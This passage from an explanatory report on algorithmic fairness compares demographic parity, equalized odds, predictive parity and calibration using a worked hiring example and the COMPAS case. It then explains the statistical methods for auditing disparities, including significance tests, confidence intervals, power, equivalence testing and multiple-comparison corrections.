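An employer could therefore pass the test by interviewing nearly everyone and leaving the real choice to a later stage. The 1978 preamble notes that ranking applicants by score is likely to have a greater adverse effect than using the scores only to screen out unqualified people. It requires evidence strong enough to justify the ranking, which is a stricter standard than showing that low scorers can't do the job.

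### Equal rates with careless choices

Demographic parity requires an employer to select the same share of each group, but it doesn't govern which people the employer selects. Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply for a job, and half of each group can do it. The employer picks 276 men from the 300 who are qualified, then draws 184 women at random from all 400, so both selection rates are 46%. Every man selected can do the job, but about 92 of the women selected can't. The employer's records will then seem to show that women perform badly.

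Dwork and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. They report that something similar apparently happens in practice, when audited firms interview enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the best ones. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian reply that an audit of final hires would expose this tactic.

That works when the firm interviews weak candidates and then rejects them, but not when it hires them, because the hiring rates are then also equal and the harm appears only in later performance.

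An organization can choose badly without meaning to. In another of Dwork and colleagues' examples, one group steers its most talented students toward engineering and the other steers them toward finance. An organization that doesn't know this recruits from economics and selects from both groups at equal rates, but gets the strongest people from one and weaker people from the other. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) describes a more cynical method, reverse tokenism, in which a decision maker turns down a few strong candidates from one group as an excuse for turning down equally strong candidates from another.

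### The argument for equal rates

These cases show that parity isn't enough for fairness, but it might still be necessary. The argument that it is runs roughly as follows:

1. The men and women who apply are equally able as groups, or would be if not for past injustice.
2. If the records show fewer able women, the difference therefore comes from mismeasurement or from that injustice.
3. Neither of these should reduce women's chances of selection.
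4. The employer should therefore select men and women at equal rates.

Mismeasurement is the easier case. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of two groups that reoffend equally often, where police are much more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime. A model trained on arrests will rate that group as riskier, and few people would defend giving its members longer sentences because of that rating.

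Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish what a decision maker wants to know, such as an applicant's ability, from what it can observe, such as a test score. They describe two worldviews. Under "what you see is what you get", the observations accurately reflect ability. Under "we're all equal", the groups have essentially the same distribution of ability, so a gap in the observations is an error. They prove that under the second worldview, giving the groups equal outcomes guarantees non-discrimination, a result that follows almost directly from the assumption of equal ability. Under the first, fairness means treating similar individuals similarly, and forcing group outcomes to match is unfair.

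The hiring records are consistent with either worldview, so an employer can't use them to tell which one is correct. They show 300 qualified men and 160 qualified women. If the managers misjudged 40 women, as in the worked example, an employer that trusts the records misses 40 qualified women. If the records are right, an employer that insists on a 50% rate for both groups has to recommend 40 unqualified women, and one that cuts the men's rate to 40% has to turn away 60 qualified men.

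Even if the groups are equally able, raising the women's selection rate doesn't by itself correct the bad labels. If the employer picks 40 extra women at random from the 240 the model rejected, only about seven of them will be among the 40 the model wrongly rejected. The argument's first step also has a gap, because two groups can be equally able in the population while their applicants differ in ability.

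### When the recorded difference is real

The main objection to demographic parity is that some recorded differences between groups are accurate and matter for the decision. Bargh and colleagues give a hypothetical bank where 2,000 of 6,000 experienced workers repaid their mortgages on time, but only 200 of 2,000 younger workers did. If the bank approves a third of each group, it lends to about 667 younger workers, and at least 467 of them won't repay on time. That is bad for the bank and probably for many of the borrowers. Bargh and colleagues recommend checking base rates before relying on parity. The advice is sensible for repayment, which a bank can observe fairly directly, but much less useful when the base rate comes from managers' opinions.

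Dwork and colleagues show how severe the conflict can be. Suppose almost everyone in a small minority has a low credit score, as do some members of the majority. If a lender must treat people with similar scores alike and also make good offers to both groups equally often, it ends up giving everyone the same mix of offers, whatever their score.

Defenders of parity can reply that a difference may be real and still be unjust. Friedler and colleagues allow for this in a second reading of "we're all equal." In this reading, the groups do differ, but for reasons outside people's control, such as the quality of a neighborhood school, so the decision should treat them as equal. To act on this idea, Dwork and colleagues keep the requirement to treat similar people alike within each group but relax it across groups, where they match people as closely as they can. The strongest minority applicants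 are then treated like the strongest majority applicants, which also rules out careless selection.

This reply is more convincing for some decisions than for others. Friedler and colleagues draw on the economist John Roemer, who argues that society should equalize opportunities up to some point in a person's life and hold people responsible for their own choices and effort after that. A college can reasonably admit students for undeveloped potential because it will teach them. A hospital hiring a surgeon to start next week needs someone who can already operate, even if some applicants can't for unfair reasons. Most jobs fall between these cases, depending partly on how much training the employer is willing to provide.

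Under the federal guidelines, unequal selection rates are a reason to ask for evidence, which avoids a choice between the worldviews. Under the text in EEOC (2024), in force before the agency's recent move toward rescission, a selection procedure with an adverse impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer validates it or justifies it in some other way. Validation often means showing that scores predict a measure of job performance. But if that measure is the managers' own ratings, the model in the worked example will pass perfectly, and the 40 qualified women will still be rejected.

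## Why fairness metrics conflict

An auditor who has an outcome for each applicant can also check whether the model selected the right people. There are several such checks, and a model that passes one often has to fail another. The example here assumes for now that the employer's records are accurate, so 300 of the 600 men and 160 of the 400 women are qualified, which makes the base rates 50% and 40%.

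### Four measures from one table

Suppose the model recommends 300 men and 160 women, as before, but makes some mistakes:

| | Men recommended | Men rejected | Women recommended | Women rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 240 | 60 | 128 | 32 |
| Unqualified | 60 | 240 | 32 | 208 |

The true positive rate is the share of qualified people the model recommends. It is 80% for both men (240/300) and women (128/160), so the false negative rate, the share of qualified people the model misses, is 20% for both. The false positive rate is the share of unqualified people the model recommends, which is 20% for men (60/300) and 13% for women (32/240). Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of recommended people who are qualified, and it is 80% for both sexes.

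Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a condition they named equalized odds:

P(selected | Y = y, group a) = P(selected | Y = y, group b), for y = 1 and y = 0

Equalized odds requires groups to have equal true positive rates (y = 1, qualified) and equal false positive rates (y = 0, unqualified). Equal opportunity is a weaker version that requires only equal true positive rates. The model in the table satisfies equal opportunity but not equalized odds, because unqualified men are more likely to get an interview than unqualified women.

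Predictive parity turns the condition around and requires equal precision:

P(Y = 1 | selected, group a) = P(Y = 1 | selected, group b)

The model satisfies this metric. A qualified applicant will care more about the true positive rate, since it gives her chance of an interview, while a manager with a list of recommended candidates will care more about precision.

Calibration applies to scores instead of yes-or-no recommendations. It requires that people with the same score have the same chance of being qualified, whatever their group:

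P(Y = 1 | score = s, group a) = P(Y = 1 | score = s, group b)

A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity. If an employer recommends everyone who scores at least 0.6, and most of the recommended men score 0.9 while most of the recommended women score 0.6, a larger share of the recommended men will turn out to be qualified.

### Parity against equalized odds

A perfect predictor meets equalized odds because it makes no errors, but its impact ratio here is still 0.80. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity because it rules out the perfect predictor when base rates differ.

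With the same 460 places, parity requires the employer to select 276 men and 184 women. Even if it chooses as well as possible, it rejects 24 qualified men. It also selects 24 unqualified women, because only 160 women are qualified. The second row below shows this case.

| Selection | Impact ratio | True positive rate (men, women) | False positive rate (men, women) | Precision (men, women) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
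| Perfect predictor: 300 men, 160 women | 0.80 | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% |
| Best choice under parity: 276 men, 184 women | 1.00 | 92%, 100% | 0%, 10% | 100%, 87% |
| Imperfect model above: 300 men, 160 women | 0.80 | 80%, 80% | 20%, 13% | 80%, 80% |
| The same model plus 16 unqualified women | 0.88 | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% | 80%, 73% |
| Lottery: 276 men, 184 women | 1.00 | 46%, 46% | 46%, 46% | 50%, 40% |

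The employer could equalize precision in the second row and keep parity by replacing 36 of the qualified men with 36 unqualified men, which would lower the men's precision to 87% as well. This would satisfy both metrics but benefit only the 36 unqualified men.

Only the lottery has both parity and equalized odds. Bargh and colleagues prove that this is no accident. If p is a group's base rate, and TPR and FPR are its true and false positive rates, then

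selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

When both groups have the same TPR and FPR, subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

difference in selection rates = (difference in base rates) × (TPR − FPR)

The right-hand side is zero only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. In the second case, the model is no more likely to select qualified people than unqualified ones, so it does no better than random selection. In the fourth row of the table, the difference is 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.20), or 6 percentage points. For the perfect predictor, it is 10 points. So among models that meet equalized odds, the better the model distinguishes qualified people from unqualified ones, the wider the gap in selection rates.

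Groups can have equal selection rates but unequal error rates, or the reverse. In one version of Bargh and colleagues' hypothetical bank, a first screening passes 30% of younger workers and 30% of experienced workers. In each group, it passes 70% of those who would repay on time. But it also passes 26% of the younger workers who wouldn't, compared with 10% of the experienced ones. Bargh and colleagues point out that a Dutch framework for checking risk profiling recommends a parity test but doesn't mention error rates.

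### Equalized odds against predictive parity

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) derives the more famous conflict, which doesn't involve parity, from an identity that holds for any table like the first one. In a group of N people, pN are qualified, FNR is the false negative rate, and PPV is precision.

1. The model selects (1 − FNR) × pN qualified people.
2. It also selects FPR × (1 − p)N unqualified people.
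3. Among those it selects, the ratio of unqualified to qualified people is (1 − PPV)/PPV, by the definition of precision.

Setting the ratio in step 3 equal to the second number divided by the first, and solving for FPR, gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the best choice under parity, p/(1 − p) for women is 0.4/0.6, and the ratio of unqualified to qualified women selected is 24/160. The model selects every qualified woman, so the third factor is 1. The product is 0.10, which matches the table. For the imperfect model, the identity gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 20% for men and 0.67 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 13% for women.

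In that last pair, only the first factor differs between the sexes, and it depends only on the base rate. So if two groups have different base rates, a model with equal precision and equal false negative rates must have unequal false positive rates. The only useful exception is a model with 100% precision. For example, a model that recommended 240 men and 128 women, all of them qualified, would have no false positives in either group and would miss 20% of the qualified people in both.

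Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They consider three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group, so that 70% of the men who score 0.7 are qualified, and 70% of the women.
- Qualified people have the same average score in both groups.
- Unqualified people have the same average score in both groups.

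The theorem is that all three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. The reason is short. In a calibrated group, the average score over everyone equals the base rate p. If qualified people average y and unqualified people average x, then py + (1 − p)x = p, which rearranges to

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

If qualified men and qualified women both average 0.80, unqualified men must average 0.20 and unqualified women 0.13. Both averages can match across the groups only if the share of qualified people, p, is the same in each group, or if prediction is perfect, with qualified people averaging y = 1 and unqualified people x = 0. The theorem applies to any method of assigning scores, including estimates by a panel of people.

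### COMPAS

These results arose from a dispute over criminal justice. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica investigated COMPAS, Northpointe's tool for scoring defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly in deciding whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained the scores through a public records request and matched them to later arrests. They treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. A positive prediction is now the unfavorable one, the reverse of the earlier usage, and a false positive is someone the tool wrongly marked as a risk.

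| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Scored 5 or more, among those with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Scored 4 or less, among those with a new arrest (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among those who scored 5 or more (precision) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the middle rows that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" that conclusion. The company relied on measures like the one in the last row. A high score meant about the same chance of a new arrest for either race, so COMPAS roughly satisfied predictive parity. Another group of researchers found that COMPAS was also calibrated by race.

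Both sides' calculations were correct. When reoffending rates are 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, a tool with equal precision for both groups must have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both. Suppose COMPAS had achieved its overall precision (61%) and overall false negative rate (37%) in both groups. Chouldechova's identity then gives false positive rates of 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants, which is most of the gap ProPublica found. She also calculated that lowering the Black false positive rate to the white rate, while holding precision at the white level, would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend, instead of 28%.

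So the error rates don't show that Northpointe built the tool badly, or that it used a harsher standard for Black defendants. But the gap can still harm Black defendants who don't reoffend. Chouldechova shows that if a high score brings a heavier penalty, their average penalty exceeds that of white defendants who don't reoffend by the added penalty times the gap in false positive rates. If a high score meant an extra year in jail, the difference would be about two and a half months. Longer criminal records don't fully explain the gap. Among people who didn't reoffend, the odds of a high score were still 1.7 times as high for Black defendants after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offenses and the seriousness of the charge.

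COMPAS did poorly on Northpointe's own kind of test when it was used to compare women with men. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

The data from this investigation became a standard test case for fairness research. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) later reported a significant data-processing mistake in the two-year files. The exact percentages are therefore somewhat uncertain, but the identity does not depend on them.

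### How close is close enough?

The theorems concern exact equality, which auditors do not demand. Suppose the employer slightly lowers the imperfect model's threshold for women, so that it recommends 12 more women, 4 of them qualified. The women's true positive rate is then 82.5%, their false positive rate is 17% and their precision is 77%. Each is within 5 points of the men's figure, even though the base rates are 10 points apart.

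In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Bell, Bynum and colleagues systematically counted the possible combinations of false positive rates, false negative rates and precision that differ by no more than 5 points between groups. They found many as long as the groups' base rates differed by less than 20 points, and more when base rates were near 50% and when precision was high. Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that equalizing these metrics approximately requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction. The 2023 results are consistent with that proof and show that the approximation can be fairly loose.

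They then used real data to find the list lengths at which a selection could meet all three conditions if 30% of those selected were errors. For loan defaults in Taiwan, where the base rates for women and men were 21% and 24%, any length worked. For a diabetes dataset with base rates of 90% and 45%, only lists covering 5–10% of the patients worked. No length worked for one Ukrainian school test, even though the gap between its base rates was small, at 4% and 11%.

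This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers used the actual outcomes to find a suitable set of people, then reasoned that some model could select that set. An employer doesn't know the outcomes in advance, and its data may not contain anything that would let a model identify those people. *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder, 2022) presents a more practical demonstration, using a method that adjusts the output of an existing model. The method improved demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity together, with little loss of performance, though it left small violations of each.

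As with selection rates, a gap of the same number of percentage points matters more when the rates are low. A five-point tolerance would allow error rates of 1% for one group and 6% for another, although the second rate is six times the first.

### What equal error rates cost in accuracy

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) tested the common assumption that making a model fairer must make it noticeably less accurate. They studied four programs with limited capacity. Three came from work with governments: mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of jail in Johnson County, Kansas; housing inspections in San Jose, California; and support for 10,000 students at risk of dropping out in El Salvador. The fourth used public data on school crowdfunding.

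Before any correction, the models' true positive rate in Johnson County was about 50% higher for white people than for others, and the disparity among Salvadoran students reached 250%. The researchers set a separate threshold for each group so that the true positive rates would match, kept the number of places fixed, and tested the thresholds on later data. The disparities shrank substantially, and precision changed by no more than 1 percentage point in any of the four programs.

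One likely explanation is that the correction only swaps people near the cutoff. If the last person on the list has a 41% chance of needing help and the first person off it has a 40% chance, swapping them barely reduces accuracy. The perfect predictor in the hiring example has no such close calls, so imposing parity on it causes 48 mistakes among 1,000 applicants. Requiring equal true positive rates would cause no mistakes, since its rates are already equal.

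The programs in the study all offered limited help to people who needed it, and the researchers equalized only one rate. Other constraints can reduce accuracy more. In simulations for *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019), constraining the ratio between groups' selection rates raised classification error by about 8–10%. In one simulated dataset, requiring the groups to have the same share of mistaken selections raised that share in both groups, much like the swap of 36 men above.

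### The same standard, different error rates

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, reject the requirement that error rates be equal across groups. On their view, a decision maker should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everybody. A judge who detains every defendant with at least a 25% risk of violent crime holds all defendants to the same standard. Error rates will still usually differ between groups, because they depend on how many people in each group are far from the threshold as well as on how the judge treats people close to it. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

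In the hiring example, suppose 100 more women apply, all plainly unqualified, and the model rejects them. The women's false positive rate falls from 13% to 9%, although the model's decisions about all other applicants stay the same. Corbett-Davies and Goel give a more troubling case, in which prosecutors start pursuing minor drug offenses that mostly involve Black people. The new defendants are low-risk, so judges release them. The false positive rate for Black defendants falls, even though the policy has probably hurt Black people.

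They also estimate what equal error rates would require in Broward County, where 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants had a new arrest for a violent offense. If the right threshold for detention is a 25% risk, the least costly way to equalize false positive rates is to detain white defendants at 17% risk and Black defendants at 31%. (The 2018 text gives these figures for the opposite groups, but its argument only makes sense with them swapped.) White defendants then face too strict a standard, and, assuming that most violence occurs within communities, Black communities bear more risk from people the judge should have detained.

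Hardt and colleagues argued that equalized odds gives companies a reason to collect better data on groups for which their predictions are poor. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that a high false positive rate needn't mean poor predictions. Their model ranked risk slightly more accurately among Black defendants than among white defendants, scoring 0.76 against 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They could equalize the false positive rates by discarding information about Black defendants until the score for that group fell to 0.57.

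This is a strong argument against treating an error-rate gap as proof of discrimination, but a weaker one for relying on calibrated scores, as Corbett-Davies and Goel recognize. A bank that wanted to avoid lending to Black applicants could score everyone by zip code alone. If Black and white residents of each zip code default equally often, the scores are calibrated, and the bank can still refuse creditworthy Black applicants because they live in poorer areas. An auditor using the single-threshold standard therefore has to ask what information the model ignored.

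### When the outcomes are wrong

The analysis so far has assumed that the records are accurate. In the earlier version of the example where they are not, the managers wrongly marked down 40 qualified women, so 200 women can do the job and the true base rates are equal. We also assume that the 24 extra women selected under parity all come from those 40.

| | By the records (men, women) | In truth (men, women) |
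|---|---|---|
| "Perfect" predictor: true positive rate | 100%, 100% | 100%, 80% |
| Best choice under parity: true positive rate | 92%, 100% | 92%, 92% |
| Best choice under parity: false positive rate | 0%, 10% | 0%, 0% |
| Best choice under parity: precision | 100%, 87% | 100%, 100% |

The audit reaches the wrong conclusion about both models. The predictor that passed every outcome-based test misses a fifth of the qualified women, while the selection that seemed to favor unqualified women satisfies every metric. Parity also reduces accuracy less than it appeared to, because the 24 decisions about women that were counted among the 48 mistakes were correct.

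Switching to another outcome-based metric won't help, because equalized odds, equal opportunity, predictive parity and calibration all use the same outcome labels. In a related result, Hardt and colleagues prove that situations with different causes, which most people would judge differently, can produce identical data on group, prediction and outcome. No test that uses only those three facts can tell such situations apart.

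The COMPAS figures have this weakness too, because they count arrests rather than crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch Black offenders more often than white offenders, the true base rates are closer together than 51% and 39%, and both ProPublica's and Northpointe's figures could be misleading. Predicting arrests for violent offenses, as Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest, would reduce the problem but not remove it, since researchers believe the racial bias in those arrests is smaller.

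Demographic parity escapes this problem because it uses no labels: the women's impact ratio is 0.80 whether 160 of them are qualified or 200.

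## What a sample of decisions can and cannot show

The women's impact ratio depends on which 1,000 people applied. An auditor who only wants to describe those applicants needs only the ratio. But auditors usually want to know how the model would treat the much larger number of people who might apply, and a different 1,000 of them could produce a ratio of 0.75 or 0.90.

The model typically gives the same résumé the same score every time, so chance comes from which people are in the sample. The calculations below assume a random sample with no missing records, which auditors often can't take for granted.

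### Could chance explain the gap?

The two-proportion z-test compares the observed gap with the gaps that chance alone would produce.

1. Suppose the model recommends men and women at the same underlying rate. The best estimate of that rate is 460/1,000, or 0.46.
2. The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary from sample to sample. Here it is √(0.46 × 0.54 × (1/600 + 1/400)) = 0.032.
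3. The test statistic is the observed gap divided by the standard error: z = 0.10/0.032 = 3.1.

If the underlying rates were equal, a gap at least this large in either direction would turn up in about 2 samples out of 1,000. That frequency, 0.002, is the p-value. It is not the chance that the underlying rates are equal. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05, which corresponds to a z of about 2.

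Suppose the auditor examines only a random tenth of the files and finds the same rates, with 30 of 60 men and 16 of 40 women recommended. The standard error rises to 0.102, z falls to 1.0 and the p-value is 0.33. If the model recommended men and women at equal rates overall, a sample of this size would still show a gap at least this large about a third of the time.

### A range for the impact ratio

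A confidence interval tells the auditor more than the test does, because it shows which ratios are consistent with the data. Ratios are easier to handle as logarithms, since half the men's rate and twice the men's rate are then equally far from parity. With selection rates p and group sizes n, the standard error of the log ratio is

SE = √((1 − p_women)/(n_women × p_women) + (1 − p_men)/(n_men × p_men))

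For all 1,000 applicants, the standard error of the log ratio is √(0.6/160 + 0.5/300) = 0.074. The logarithm of 0.80 is −0.223, so the 95% interval is −0.223 ± 1.96 × 0.074, which converts back to ratios of 0.69 to 0.92. If auditors repeated this procedure on many random samples, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true ratio.

| Sample | Impact ratio | z | 95% interval for the ratio |
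|---|---|---|---|
| 600 men, 400 women | 0.80 | 3.1 | 0.69 to 0.92 |
| 60 men, 40 women | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.51 to 1.26 |

The larger sample makes parity implausible but doesn't show whether the model meets the four-fifths threshold. The smaller one is consistent with women's chance of a recommendation being half that of men or a quarter higher.

### How many decisions an audit needs

Power is the probability that a test will detect a gap that really exists. If the true rates are 50% and 40%, a sample of 60 men and 40 women gives a significant result only about one time in six. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each group is approximately

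n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

In the formula, 1.96 is the significance cutoff and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. With rates of 50% and 40%, the formula gives 385 people per group. Halving the gap, to 50% and 45%, raises that to about 1,560.

More selective employers need many more records, even when the impact ratio stays the same:

| True selection rates | Impact ratio | People needed per group |
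|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 0.80 | 385 |
| 20% and 16% | 0.80 | about 1,440 |
| 5% and 4% | 0.80 | about 6,740 |

An employer that interviews 5% of applicants could therefore have a ratio of 0.80 for years without an audit being likely to confirm it.

### Significant but too small to matter

In a large sample, by contrast, even a small gap can be statistically significant. Suppose 60,000 men and 40,000 women apply, and the model recommends 50% of the men and 49% of the women. The impact ratio is 0.98, but z is 3.1, the same as in the original example. A z statistic depends on both the size of the gap and the amount of data, so it can't show on its own whether the gap is large enough to matter.

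Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, combine a significance test with a minimum effect size. They examined car insurance quotes for the same driver profile from 34 Illinois insurers across 923 zip codes. To look for proxies, they estimated the association between a rating factor and price with and without controlling for a zip code's minority status. If the association shifted, the factor was partly a proxy for minority status. They flagged an insurer only if the shift was statistically significant and at least 10% of the original estimate. All 34 insurers had significant shifts, but only 16 met the 10% minimum, a threshold Huang and Hooker describe as a researcher's judgment.

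The usual formula found no significant shifts. It treats the two estimates as independent, but both come from the same list of prices, so it overstates the uncertainty. (According to another passage in the paper, the correction changed the result for 17 insurers, so the exact count is unclear.) An overstated standard error can hide a disparity, just as a small sample can.

### Why finding nothing doesn't show parity

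An employer with the 100-person sample could truthfully report "no statistically significant disparity". But the interval for the same data includes a ratio of 0.51, so the result is very weak evidence that the model treats women equally. If auditors accepted such a result as a pass, employers could improve their chances of passing by supplying less data.

Cen and Alur connect this to the burden of proof. If a test presumes compliance, the auditor has to produce convincing evidence of a violation. Presuming a violation shifts the burden to the company, which then has a reason to give the auditor more data because it must produce convincing evidence of compliance.

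Equivalence testing takes the second approach. Huang and Hooker adapt it from drug regulation, where manufacturers use it to show that two products have sufficiently similar effects. The auditor chooses a band of acceptable ratios. A lower limit of 0.80 for women corresponds to an upper limit of 1/0.80 = 1.25, at which men would be at the same disadvantage. The system passes if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the band, which is the same as rejecting, at the 5% level, both the hypothesis that the ratio is too low and the hypothesis that it is too high. The system fails if the interval lies entirely outside the band, and otherwise the verdict is "insufficient information".

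| Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | z | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 of 600 | 160 of 400 | 0.80 | 3.1 | 0.71 to 0.90 | Insufficient information |
| 30 of 60 | 16 of 40 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.55 to 1.17 | Insufficient information |
| 300 of 600 | 120 of 400 | 0.60 | 6.3 | 0.52 to 0.69 | Fail |
| 3,000 of 6,000 | 1,880 of 4,000 | 0.94 | 2.9 | 0.91 to 0.97 | Pass |

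The system in the last row passes even though its disparity is statistically significant. The original example neither passes nor fails, and if its true ratio is exactly 0.80, collecting more data will rarely change that.

The reversed burden is hard on small organizations. Even a model with perfect parity has an 80% chance of passing only if each group has about 340 people when the model selects half of them, or about 3,100 when it selects a tenth. Treating "insufficient information" as a failure would penalize many employers simply for having few applicants.

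The result also depends on who sets the band. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) describes a vendor's evaluation of its own software for deciding whether an insurer should approve a treatment in advance. The vendor checked whether confidence intervals for the gaps in error rates fell within a tolerance band it had set beforehand. Setting the band beforehand keeps a company from adjusting it to fit the results, but the company can still make it too wide.

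*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) also uses a tolerance but requires the auditor to show that the gap exceeds it. The paper applies this method to COMPAS. Among defendants with high scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were later arrested again. The paper estimates with 90% confidence that the gap is at least 2.5 percentage points. It concludes that COMPAS violates a 1-point tolerance, but the data don't establish that it violates a 3-point tolerance.

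Their bound is too high because it assumes the white rate is known exactly, although that rate was estimated from only about 850 people. Allowing for chance variation in both rates lowers the bound to about 1.3 points. At 95% confidence, it falls to about 0.6 points and no longer establishes a violation of even the 1-point tolerance.

### Sampling and testing small groups

A simple random sample can contain too few members of a small group to support conclusions about that group. If 400 of an employer's 10,000 applicants belong to an ethnic minority, a random sample of 800 will include only about 32 minority applicants. The auditor can instead stratify, dividing the applicants into groups and sampling each separately. Taking all 400 minority applicants and 400 of the other 9,600 gives a far more precise comparison for the same amount of work. Stratifying by month or office also prevents the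 sample from missing a busy hiring season or a small site.

Oversampling distorts the overall selection rate but not the comparison between the two groups' rates, provided the auditor samples at random within each group. If the model selects 40% of the minority applicants and 50% of the others, the sample's overall rate is 45%, while the true figure is 49.6%. To correct this, the auditor counts each of the 400 other applicants in the sample 24 times, since each represents 24 people.

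Weights are also necessary if some people within a group were more likely to enter the sample than others. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) weights each case by how common it is in the population relative to how often the auditor samples it. In an experiment with insurance data, some regions were sampled more heavily than others. The weighted test still kept false alarms at the intended rate but needed more data to detect a disparity.

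The z-test relies on an approximation that becomes unreliable when the counts are very small. If a model recommends seven of ten men and two of ten women, the z-test gives a p-value of 0.025. Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation by counting the possible outcomes. There are 167,960 ways to choose nine people from the 20. Of these, 5,860 include two women or fewer, and another 5,860 include two men or fewer. If every choice were equally likely, a result at least this lopsided would occur 11,720/167,960 = 7.0% of the time. The gap is therefore significant at the 5% level under the z-test but not under the exact test.

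Groups shrink quickly when the auditor combines traits. Six racial categories, three age bands and two sexes make 36 intersectional groups, such as Black women over 45. With 1,000 applicants, the average group has 28 people, and some have one or two. New York's rule allows an auditor to omit a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which can hide a disparity that affects only that group.

### Testing many groups at once

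Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a model treats every group equally and an auditor runs 20 independent tests on it, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. This prevents most false alarms but makes the tests miss many real disparities.

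The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups flagged, instead of trying to prevent even one. To keep that share at 5%, the auditor does the following:

1. Test each of the m groups and rank the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the k-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × k/m.
3. Find the largest k for which the p-value is at or below that limit, and flag the groups ranked 1 to k.

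Suppose tests of ten groups give p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.035, 0.045 and five values above 0.2. The limits for the first five are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so the procedure flags three groups. Uncorrected tests would flag five, and the Bonferroni correction would flag only one.

The procedure is easy to justify when the groups don't overlap, because their tests are then independent. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023), Cherian and Candès prove that it also works for large samples with overlapping groups, such as "women" and "women over 45", if the outcome is binary, as a recommendation is. Their proof doesn't cover cases where the auditor must also estimate the rate used for comparison, such as the men's rate in the hiring example, but their experiments suggest it works there too.

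Tang and colleagues simulated the tradeoff between false alarms and missed disparities, dividing 1,000 cases among 26 groups of about 38. They tolerated disparities of up to a quarter of a standard deviation. When every group's disparity was exactly at that limit, their strict test, with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, wrongly flagged at least one group in 5% of simulated audits. Their most sensitive test did so in 90%. When every group exceeded the limit by a fifth of a standard deviation, the strict test detected 12% of the violations and the sensitive test detected 46%. An auditor might reasonably use the sensitive test to choose which groups to investigate, but not to accuse a company of discrimination.

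### Size-adaptive testing

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a procedure that changes the test according to group size.

1. Count the selected and rejected people in the group, and the selected and rejected people outside it.
2. If all four counts are at least 30, use a Wald test, a large-sample test much like the z-test above.
3. Otherwise, use a Bayesian test. This starts by treating every combination of the four shares as equally plausible, then updates those plausibilities with the data.
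4. Draw many possible pairs of selection rates from the updated distribution and calculate the gap for each pair.
5. Report a disparity if zero lies outside the middle 95% of those gaps.

For the 1,000 applicants, the smallest count is 160, so the procedure uses the Wald test. In the random tenth, only 16 women are selected, so it switches to the Bayesian test. That test puts the women's rate between about 29 percentage points below the men's and 10 above, a range that includes zero. At this sample size, the Wald interval would be almost the same.

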